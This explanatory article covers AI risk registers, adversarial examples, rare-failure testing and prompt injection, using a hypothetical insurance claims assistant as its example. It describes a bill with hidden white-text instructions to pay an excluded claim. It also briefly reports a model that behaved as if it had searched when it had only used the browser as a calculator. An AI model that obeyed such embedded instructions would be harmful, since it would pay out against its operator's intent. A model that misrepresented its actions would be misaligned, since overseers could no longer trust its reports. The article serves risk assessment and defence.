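# Adversarial inputs and edge cases in AI risk registers

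## What is an AI risk register, and what does an assessment of expected behaviour cover?

An AI risk register is a table an organisation uses to track what could go wrong with an artificial intelligence system. Each row lists one risk, its estimated likelihood and harm, the organisation's response, and the person responsible for it. Registers come from general risk management, where they also cover risks such as storms, theft and attacks on computer networks.

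The risks listed in the table depend on how the organisation looks for them. Developers usually have a typical user and a typical input in mind, and two kinds of input differ from these. A manipulated input, or adversarial input, is one that somebody has chosen or altered to make the system fail. An edge case is an unusual but natural situation that the developers did not design the system for or hardly tested. A company that considers neither can still produce a well-organised register, but it is unclear how much that register misses.

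### The fields of a register

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a risk register as a store of what an organisation knows about its risks, including what it learns about them over time. This definition comes from a circular of the US government's budget office. The guide also gives the definition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), "record of information about identified risks", which covers only risks that have already been identified.

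Their template has twelve fields: a number, a priority, a description, a category, the likelihood, the impact, an exposure rating that combines those two, the type, cost and description of the response, the risk owner and the current status. In their sample register, the theft of a PC from the reception area has a likelihood of 0.75 and an impact of 0.1. The exposure is 7.5%, which the organisation accepts without spending anything. A ransomware attack on the financial systems has a likelihood and an impact of 0.9 each, for an exposure of about 80%. The organisation responds by dividing up the internal network and improving the backups, at a cost of $3.7 million, and the row lists an owner and a deputy.

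The description field in a risk register needs to set out a chain of events from cause to effect, called a risk scenario. Quinn and colleagues point out that "I'm worried about floods" is no use as an entry, because nobody can estimate its likelihood or cost. In their improved version, a hurricane causes a storm surge, the surge floods the data centre, file servers break and the business loses revenue.

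### How a company fills in a row

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial), has published a risk management guide whose method a small company could follow with a spreadsheet (AESIA, 2025). It is one of sixteen guides that grew out of a trial with twelve "high-risk" systems from Spanish companies, according to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025). High-risk uses are those for which the EU's AI Act sets a long list of requirements. The guides are not binding. They also predate the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that has applied since 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). AESIA had announced that it would revise the guides once the amendment passed.

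AESIA's running example is a system that helps an employer decide whom to promote. Before scoring anything, the company sets a limit on the risk it will accept. This limit can be high for a program that recommends films but should be very low for one that doses insulin. The promotion system's limit is 4 on a scale that runs to 15.

The company next identifies risks by listing the components of the system, then the threats to each component, then the weaknesses that would let a threat through. If the training data contain too many or too few examples of some group of employees, the system may discriminate. The person in charge of the data could also leak employees' personal details, on purpose or by accident.

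The company then scores each risk. Probability runs from 1 (unlikely) through 2 (probable) to 3 (very likely), and impact from 1 (very low or none) to 5 (very high or critical). The score is the product:

risk = probability × impact

AESIA gives the data disclosure a probability of 3, because in the example no access controls protect the database, and an impact of 4, because disclosure would violate a fundamental right. The risk score is 3 × 4 = 12, three times the limit. Discrimination in promotions scores 3 × 3 = 9, which is also over the limit.

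A risk that scores above the limit needs a response, and AESIA offers the same four options as Quinn and colleagues. The company can mitigate the risk with new controls, avoid it by giving up the activity, transfer it (by insurance, for instance) or accept it. An insurance payout may compensate the company, but it doesn't protect the employee whose file leaked. In the example, the company mitigates the risk with a system that restricts who may see which data, and the score drops from 12 to 4. Access controls don't change the impact, so the probability must have fallen from 3 to 1. AESIA treats a score of exactly 4 as acceptable. The company documents the remaining risk, called the residual risk, sets dates for review, and adds new risks as they come to light, including any found in data from the system's use after its release.

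With a limit of 4, seven of the fifteen possible combinations pass. An impact of 5 never passes, since even the lowest probability gives a score of 5. An impact of 4 passes only if the company rates the event "unlikely", so the result for these serious harms depends heavily on that judgement. AESIA describes the exercise as qualitative and subjective, and because the numbers are ranks, a score of 12 does not mean three times as much risk as a score of 4.

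These calculations all start from the list of identified risks. AESIA warns that only an identified risk can receive a score and a response, and that a risk the organisation fails to identify stays completely outside the risk management system. (The English translation is unclear about what stays outside, but AESIA's Spanish text is clear that it is the risk.) Somebody may correct an underrated risk's score the next year, because the risk has a row, an owner and a review date. An overlooked risk has none of these, so the register looks exactly as it would if the risk did not exist.

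### A claims assistant and its first register

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI assistant to handle 200,000 claims a year for damage to homes and belongings. Customers email their bills and photographs. The assistant reads the documents, checks them against the policy, and pays amounts of up to €1,000 without human review.

The example is realistic. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, notes that insurers increasingly use AI in claims management, as well as in pricing, underwriting and fraud detection. It names risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover as the high-risk uses in insurance. Claims management is not among them, so the insurer in the example borrows AESIA's scale, with the same limit of 4, because it is convenient.

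Its project team reviews the specification and a sample of last year's claims, and asks what could go wrong when customers send in claims and the assistant processes them. The team writes three rows.

| Risk | Probability (1–3) | Impact (1–5) | Score | Response | Score afterwards | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount: the assistant misreads a bill and pays too much or too little | 3 | 2 | 6 | Mitigate: a second program compares each payment with the total on the bill | 2 × 2 = 4 | Head of claims |
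| Unequal treatment: the assistant refuses or underpays one group of customers more often than others | 2 | 3 | 6 | Mitigate: monthly comparison of outcomes between groups | 1 × 3 = 3 | Compliance officer |
| Data leak: the assistant sends one customer's documents to another | 2 | 4 | 8 | Mitigate: access limited to the file of the current claim | 1 × 4 = 4 | Data protection officer |

The scores are defensible. Some misread bills are almost certain among 200,000 claims, so the likelihood is 3. The impact is 2 because the payment limit keeps any one overpayment small. The impact scores for unequal treatment and for a leak follow AESIA's figures for discrimination and disclosure. After the responses, every row scores 4 or less, and the insurer accepts the remaining risk.

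In the table, an overpayment costs the insurer money, while an underpayment, an unfair refusal or a leak hurts a customer. A company's general risk register can cover both kinds of harm, but European product rules are mainly concerned with harm to customers. The draft European standard in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, and it expressly excludes the management of risks to organisations themselves. A trick that only costs the insurer money could therefore matter a good deal on the company's own register but hardly at all under that standard.

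### What the three rows have in common

Every row describes a mistake in ordinary operation. The team has made an expected-behaviour assessment, which is a risk assessment that considers only intended users giving typical inputs for the intended purpose (roughly, the use and conditions that the provider has specified). This assessment is useful because nearly all of the 200,000 claims fit its assumptions, and a customer who is underpaid because of a misread bill loses money.

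The method does not cause the limitation either. Quinn and colleagues count both malicious people and accidents among the threats that belong in a register. AESIA illustrates a threat with an outside attacker who contaminates the promotion system's training data, and its list of common sources of risk includes fraudulent use, data tampering and contexts that the designers failed to anticipate. For attacks, it refers readers to a separate cybersecurity guide; a summary on the legal news site Mondaq describes AESIA's measures against poisoned training data and adversarial attacks. Still, an assessment can easily leave out the attacker. AESIA's short table illustrating identification attributes discrimination to unbalanced training data and does not mention the outsider who contaminates the data. The harm is the same, but rebalancing the data would do little to stop an attacker.

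The insurer's team has left out four things.

The first is manipulated inputs. Suppose a customer emails a bill for a repair that the policy excludes. The bill contains an instruction to treat the damage as covered and pay at once, written in white letters on the white page so that a human reader won't see it. This is a prompt injection, which means instructions placed in text that a language model reads, so that the model acts against its intended use. The register already has a row for money paid in error, but the team chose that row's numbers and control with honest mistakes in mind. The second program would not catch this payment, because it compares the payment with the total on the bill, and the two match. The team also set the impact at 2 by assuming separate errors of at most €1,000 each, but a customer who has found a wording that works can send it again next week or sell it.

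Edge cases can cause failures without anyone meaning harm. Another customer breaks a pair of glasses on holiday in Denmark and sends in the optician's bill for 900 kroner (about €120). The team tested the assistant only on bills in euros, and it pays €900. The check again raises no alarm, because the figure on the bill matches the payment. Someone listing odd but genuine claims might well have thought of foreign currencies, but the team was working from a sample of typical claims and had no particular reason to.

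That kind of brainstorming would not have helped with a failure that rarely occurs in any single use and follows an ordinary-looking input. For example, a customer whose policy is in force has a burst pipe and submits the plumber's typed bill for €480. The assistant handles thousands of similar claims correctly but refuses this one, citing an exclusion that the policy does not contain. If that happens once in 50,000 claims, it affects about four customers a year. A trial on a thousand past claims would most probably miss it, and four refusals a year will not stand out in a monthly comparison between groups.

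Even a team that knew about this failure could score it too low. The failure is "unlikely" (1) for a single claim but "very likely" (3) over a year. With an impact of 3, the risk scores 3 per claim, which the insurer accepts, but 9 per year, which it does not. AESIA's worked example does not specify a time period. Quinn and colleagues recommend a consistent time frame for all likelihoods, but they also let an organisation leave risks of very low exposure off the register, and a team that thinks in single claims could leave this one off on that basis.

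The last omission is misuse by the system's own users. The insurer built the assistant for property damage claims, but during a backlog a claims handler starts forwarding injury claims under €1,000 to it because it is quick. The handler wants the assistant to succeed and the documents are genuine, but nobody has checked how well it handles medical reports. Misuse can also be deliberate. A handler who splits a €2,700 claim into three of €900 to avoid review by a colleague is both misusing the assistant and feeding it manipulated inputs. The insurer needs a row for that too, under either heading.

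## Why does good performance on ordinary inputs say little about manipulated ones?

A team that runs a thousand ordinary bills through the claims assistant learns roughly how often it fails on ordinary bills. Research on image recognition gave early evidence that this failure rate doesn't apply to a bill with a hidden instruction in it, and fairly simple arithmetic explains much of the reason.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

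Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied networks that recognise handwritten digits and photographs. They took images that a network labelled correctly and used optimisation to find the smallest pixel change that would produce a wrong label. They succeeded with every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

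Random changes did much less damage than deliberately chosen ones. On the digit images, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Testing only with random noise would have made the classifier seem quite robust.

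Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Error rates in the digit experiments ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. An attacker could therefore sometimes use one model to prepare images that would fool another.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even very simple models are vulnerable to manipulated inputs, a weakness many people had suspected came from the complicated, nonlinear behaviour of deep networks. They trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of ordinary images wrong. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in the direction that most increased the model's error, it got 99% of the images wrong, although people can still read such digits.

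### Why chosen changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The model gives one answer if the score is above some threshold and the other if it is below. Suppose all n weights have the same size c, some positive and some negative, and each input number can change by at most ε.

The effects of random changes mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down by ε, each change adds either +εc or −εc to the score. Each contribution has a mean of zero and a variance of ε²c², so the sum of n independent contributions has a variance of nε²c². The typical shift in the score is the square root of that, εc√n.

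An attacker who knows the weights can raise every number with a positive weight and lower every number with a negative one. Now each change adds +εc, nothing cancels, and the score shifts by εcn. The ratio between the two shifts is

εcn / εc√n = √n

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input numbers. Changes chosen to move the score therefore move it about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as random changes of the same size.

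Suppose an image is so close to the threshold that the attacker needs only a tenth of the available shift. That tenth is almost 39 standard deviations for random changes, so the chance that a random change reaches it is below one in 10³⁰⁰. A tester could try random changes for years without seeing a failure that the attacker produces on the first try.

Training on random changes helps very little for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a more complex digit-recognition network and caused errors on 89.4% of the images. The error rate under attack was 86.2% after training with random shifts of ±ε and 17.9% after training on the attacks.

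However, the √n result is exact only for linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed between linear pieces of the network many times. The pieces were denser in that direction than in random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the network is roughly linear near the image. The derivation shows how a large gap can arise, but the figure of 388 was not measured on any deep network.

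### How rare errors in noise point to nearby errors

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked how close the nearest error must be, given how often a network fails on randomly disturbed images.

Take an image that the network labels correctly and add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of size σ to each of its n numbers. Suppose the network gets 1% of these noisy copies wrong, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Only movement straight towards the boundary matters then, and that part of the noise follows a one-dimensional bell curve. Such a curve has 1% of its area more than 2.33 standard deviations out on one side, so the boundary must lie 2.33σ away. For an error rate μ, the distance is

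d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

Noise of size σ typically moves an input about σ√n, much further than the distance to the nearest error, because it changes all n of the input's numbers at once. In Ford and colleagues' example of small colour images with 3,072 numbers and noise of size 0.1, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original, while the nearest error is 0.23 away.

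A large improvement in the error rate moves the boundary relatively little. If the network fails on one noisy copy in a million instead of one in a hundred, the formula gives a distance to the nearest error of 4.75σ instead of 2.33σ. The attacker has to go only about twice as far, even though failures are 10,000 times rarer.

Real boundaries are not flat, but most of the image networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the prediction. One exception was a digit-recognition network whose special training had made it resist small chosen changes without improving its results in noise. Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that needs no assumption about the boundary. By this theorem, if 1% of the noisy copies fail, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. The theorem does not cover the clean original.

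Rare failures and manipulated inputs are therefore related, but a company can't treat them as one problem. Training against attacks lowered one network's accuracy on images with severely altered contrast to 55%, compared with 85% for the ordinary network. JPEG compression lowered another network's accuracy on very noisy images from 57% to 10%, with no attacker involved.

### When the attacker writes the input

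The claims assistant reads text, and a customer who sends in a false bill can write anything, not just make small changes. The distances above are therefore a poor measure of the danger, but choosing inputs still differs from sampling them at random.

A prompt injection is direct when the user types the hostile instruction, and indirect when somebody places it in material that the system will read later, such as a web page or an email. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on real products. Instructions on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when they were invisible to the person viewing the page.

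In the repair bill example, the insurer's software gives the model its standing instructions, then the policy and the text of the bill, including the white text. The model receives all of this as language and uses it to produce its next step. A sentence in the bill that looks like an instruction can therefore affect the decision, although the insurer meant the bill only as evidence. If the model can also trigger payments, the sentence can lead to a payment. As Greshake and colleagues put it, such applications blur the line between data and instructions.

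Whether an attack is likely depends partly on what the attacker needs to know. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, and what they know and can do. The European standards body ETSI, in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), distinguishes attackers with full, partial and zero knowledge of a system's internal workings. The attacker of the linear model had full knowledge, since the attack used the model's weights. The customer with the white text may have none. Greshake and colleagues note that prompt injection takes less technical skill and less money than earlier attacks on machine learning.

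Even without an attacker, ordinary testing can't reliably show how a model will behave on new inputs. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) points out that nobody can reliably predict this behaviour, even for inputs very similar to the model's training data. An attacker can search for inputs that make the model fail, and Rescorla adds that nobody yet knows how to remove this risk entirely.

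### Where robustness stands in 2026

Developers have made progress, especially against direct attacks. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections in its tests and 97.13% of indirect ones. It therefore failed against one direct injection in 10,000 and about one indirect injection in 35. The claims assistant faces mostly indirect injections, since its customers send documents.

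High scores can also mean that a test has become too easy. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained another model to find stronger attacks.

A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, made 140 handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 while they carried out tasks in a web browser, and none succeeded. When the same models worked as coding agents, a different kind of handwritten injection succeeded up to 100% of the time. Saban attributes the difference to developers' focus on the browser, which attackers target heavily. An insurer can therefore infer little from excellent browser results about how a model will handle manipulated bills and photographs.

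Anthropic wrote in a June report that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The research institute Simula, in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, criticised the same report for playing down a decline in how well the model and its safeguards block such attacks. Both accounts can be right, because the report covers several tests.

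The most useful comparison for a risk register is between an attacker who tries once and one who keeps trying. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 browser tasks. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of the tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise them based on the model's responses, the success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five.

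The attacker's goal also made a large difference. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of tasks when they only had to change an answer, but on 7.90% when they had to change something in the application. This is somewhat reassuring for the insurer, since paying a claim looks more like changing something in the application.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

Let q be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − q. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

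1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each attempt has a q = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of k = 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 500 attempts it is over 99%. The failure rate per claim therefore understates the risk from a fraudster, who can keep submitting claims until one goes through, while an honest customer submits one and waits for the answer.

The formula makes a strong assumption of independence, and recent results fall both above and below its predictions. The table applies the formula to four models from *BrowseSafe++* and to Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The Claude figures are Anthropic's, as reported by VentureBeat.

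| Model | Success on first attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | up to 64 | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | up to 64 | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | up to 64 | 31% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | up to 64 | 85% | 92.87% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success over repeated attempts when some targets are harder than others. If an attack always succeeds on 1% of tasks and never on the other 99%, the average success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after a hundred. The formula underestimates success when the attacker learns, because the chance of success then rises from one attempt to the next. Both effects probably operate in these tests, and which one is larger depends on the model. For the insurer, the formula is a reasonable first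 guess but should not replace a test with repeated, adapted attacks.

Counting attempts can also mislead the defender. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same attack thousands of times, and that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack. By the same logic, blocking a thousand copies of one attack is little evidence that a system will block a different one.

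### Are tiny changes a realistic threat?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that much of the work on adversarial images had little to do with security. A popular example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Altering the sign this way takes effort and expertise, and may not fool the car. Knocking the sign over is easier and always works. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

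Researchers looked for a real system whose attacker would need an undetectable change and found no compelling case. Actual attackers had more freedom. Spammers write their messages from scratch, and people who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, which their viewers don't mind.

This is a good argument against putting "imperceptible pixel changes" at the top of the insurer's register. A customer who wants money for undamaged glasses could send a photograph of somebody else's broken pair. The same argument is a good reason not to treat √n as an estimate of how likely an attack is, since the derivation doesn't take into account whether anyone would attempt one.

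If anything, the objection makes ordinary test results less informative about attacks, because an attacker who may make large changes has more options. Gilmer and colleagues took a digit network that had withstood many attempts to fool it with small changes and altered the background of the images. The network got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts and with no knowledge of the network.

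The objection mostly doesn't apply to prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't have to start from a genuine document and change it slightly. The injected text on the repair bill might work just as well in black letters as in white, since nobody reviews the smaller claims.

### What the ordinary failure rate can tell the insurer

The failure rate on ordinary inputs does give some information about attacks. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the system makes a mistake. If the assistant sometimes pays for excluded repairs on honest claims, a dishonest customer can exploit that without any hidden text. The measured rate is then roughly the attacker's minimum chance of success per attempt, provided that the mistake is one the attacker wants, such as a wrongful payment rather than a wrongful refusal.

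A model's error rate on ordinary inputs does not set a maximum for its error rate on manipulated ones. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. Goodfellow, a co-author who disagreed with part of their argument, added that the number of possible errors matters less for security than whether attackers can easily find and repeat them.

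To combine the two kinds of failure, let e be the failure rate on ordinary inputs, s the success rate of attacks, and a the share of inputs that are attacks. The overall failure rate is

(1 − a)e + as

Suppose the assistant wrongly pays for an excluded repair in one of every 50,000 honest claims, or about four times a year. Suppose also that attacks succeed 2.87% of the time, as in OpenAI's indirect tests of GPT-6 Sol. If one claim in 10,000 contains an attack, the insurer can expect a successful attack roughly every two years, and honest claims still cause more of the wrong payments. If one claim in 100 contains an attack, the insurer can expect about 57 successful attacks a year.

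Estimates of *a*, the share of inputs that are manipulated, are poor. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts it observed. An insurer's share could be far lower, or could jump once a working attack spreads. Goodfellow thought it unrealistic to assume either that an attacker is never present or that one always is. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a hardened image model was worth choosing over an ordinary one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

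In the insurer's first register, wrong amounts have a probability score of 2 after the new check. That score can stay the same for honest bills, the kind the team looked at. A row for doctored bills needs its own estimates of a and s, which the team can't get from a sample of typical claims.

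## How much testing would it take to find rare failures?

A sample of typical claims is also weak evidence about rare failures on honest claims, unless the sample is very large. If the assistant wrongly refuses one valid claim in 50,000, a trial on 1,000 past claims has only about a 2% chance of including such a refusal.

### The rule of three

Let p be the unknown failure rate. Suppose the team draws n claims at random from the kind the assistant will handle, tests each one independently, and finds no failure. The probability of such a clean run is

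(1 − p)ⁿ

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a team that sees no failures in n tests can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone don't justify a stronger claim.

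| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures allowed among 200,000 claims a year | Failures allowed in a service with 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 600 a year | 30,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 60 a year | 3,000 a day |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 4 a year | 200 a day |

A widely used service could pass 10,000 tests in a row and still fail 3,000 times a day. To show that wrongful refusals are no more common than one in 50,000, the insurer would need 150,000 tests without a failure, equal to nine months' worth of claims.

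The rule also assumes that every failure is detected. If the checkers detect only a share d of failures, the bound rises to 3/(nd), so missing half of them doubles it. The insurer's automatic check on payments would never detect a wrongful refusal, so a clean run of any length is no evidence that wrongful refusals are rare.

Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than showing that it is below some limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails once in 100,000 uses. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of runs, the standard error of the measured rate is about √(p/n), so reducing it to a tenth of p takes 10 million runs.

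### How many miles should a self-driving car drive?

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by then.

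These figures assume a perfect record. To measure the same death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until 96 deaths had occurred, which would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached that distance. Its driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025, a difference far too large to be chance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently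 studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The evidence on deaths is more limited. In March, when the total was about 220 million miles, Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, a reduction of 94%, which implies that about three such crashes occurred. If one person died in those crashes, the calculation for a record with no deaths no longer applies, and reaching the same confidence would take about 435 million miles. The comparison with the national death rate is also inexact, because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Analysts pointed out this limit in Quartz (2026).

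Most of this evidence also arrived after the cars were carrying passengers. Waymo calls its road data "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to decide whether a car is ready. An insurer that wants to fill in a likelihood before release has the same problem, though on a much smaller scale.

### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Random sampling wastes most tests on cases the system handles well. A team can instead test the cases it suspects will fail more often than they occur in practice, then correct the results for this. This is called importance sampling.

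Suppose one claim in 1,000 has a bill in a foreign currency, and the assistant gets 20% of those wrong and everything else right. The overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. A thousand random claims would contain about one foreign bill, and the team would have an 18% chance of seeing any failure at all. If the team instead makes half of its 1,000 tests foreign bills, it will see about 100 failures. It tested foreign bills 500 times as often as they occur, so each failure counts as only 1/500 of a failure:

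(100 × 1/500) / 1,000 = 0.0002

The team gets the right answer from the same number of tests and also learns where the failures are. But it had to suspect foreign currencies beforehand, and it had to leave some tests for all other claims, since this method can't find failures in a group of claims that the team never samples.

Researchers have tried to automate the search for rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used data from a system's training to choose dangerous situations for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid body. Their method found catastrophic failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours, while random testing took days.

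For language models, Kim and colleagues start with random inputs, then shift each new round of tests towards inputs similar to those that failed. They used school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and found that failures were strongly clustered. On a juggling problem, one model made 82% of its mistakes when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On a recipe problem, another made 86% of its mistakes when the recipe called for one cup of water. In the best case, the search needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision, though in one of the weaker cases the reduction was less than fourfold. Kim and colleagues also had to leave out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure, which are the cases where people compiling a risk register most need help.

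If failures on honest claims cluster like this, the insurer may be able to find a cause that accounts for most of them with a few hundred well-chosen tests. However, maths problems have a handful of parts that a program can vary one at a time, and it is less clear how to do this with photographs of a flooded kitchen.

A language model can also give different answers to the same input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. A test that samples only one answer per request can easily miss the harmful ones.

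Angell and colleagues developed a way to estimate such probabilities with less work. They altered the model's internal activations so that it complied more often, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an insurer that rents a model over the internet doesn't have.

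*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find rare failures using only prompts and responses. The researchers looked for excessively long or repetitive answers, which cost money. A tester runs random prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest answers, for example, then makes small variations on those prompts, keeps the longest 10% again, and repeats the process. Three such steps reach answers so long that only one random prompt in 1,000 would produce them, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts come from a mathematical distribution over strings of text, not from customers, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in actual use.

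### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A company can also learn from tests in which nothing went wrong, if some came closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each test input is to produce the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest ones rise fairly regularly as the number of inputs increases.

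Suppose one input in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.001 (10⁻³), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.01 (10⁻²). The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 3 to 2, as the number of inputs grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be 1.33 for 10,000 inputs and 0.89 for 100,000. The worst input in 10,000 would then fail about 5% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13% of the time. A company could make this forecast after testing a thousand inputs, none of which fails more than occasionally.

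Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. They tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, among other things. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but it may be enough for a register with three levels of probability.

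*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can cause false alarms or send auditors to the wrong place. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst request were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the probabilities instead of just the ten highest, was too low 72% of the time.

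With only ten data points, an unlucky test set can move the line a lot. The experiments also covered deployments only up to 1,000 times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of requests, but checking this would be too expensive.

### Replaying real use

OpenAI has tried a more direct approach. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the release, the researchers could compare the forecasts based on these counts with what happened.

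For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. The replay was less successful at forecasting the actual rates, and for GPT-5.4 its forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

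The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

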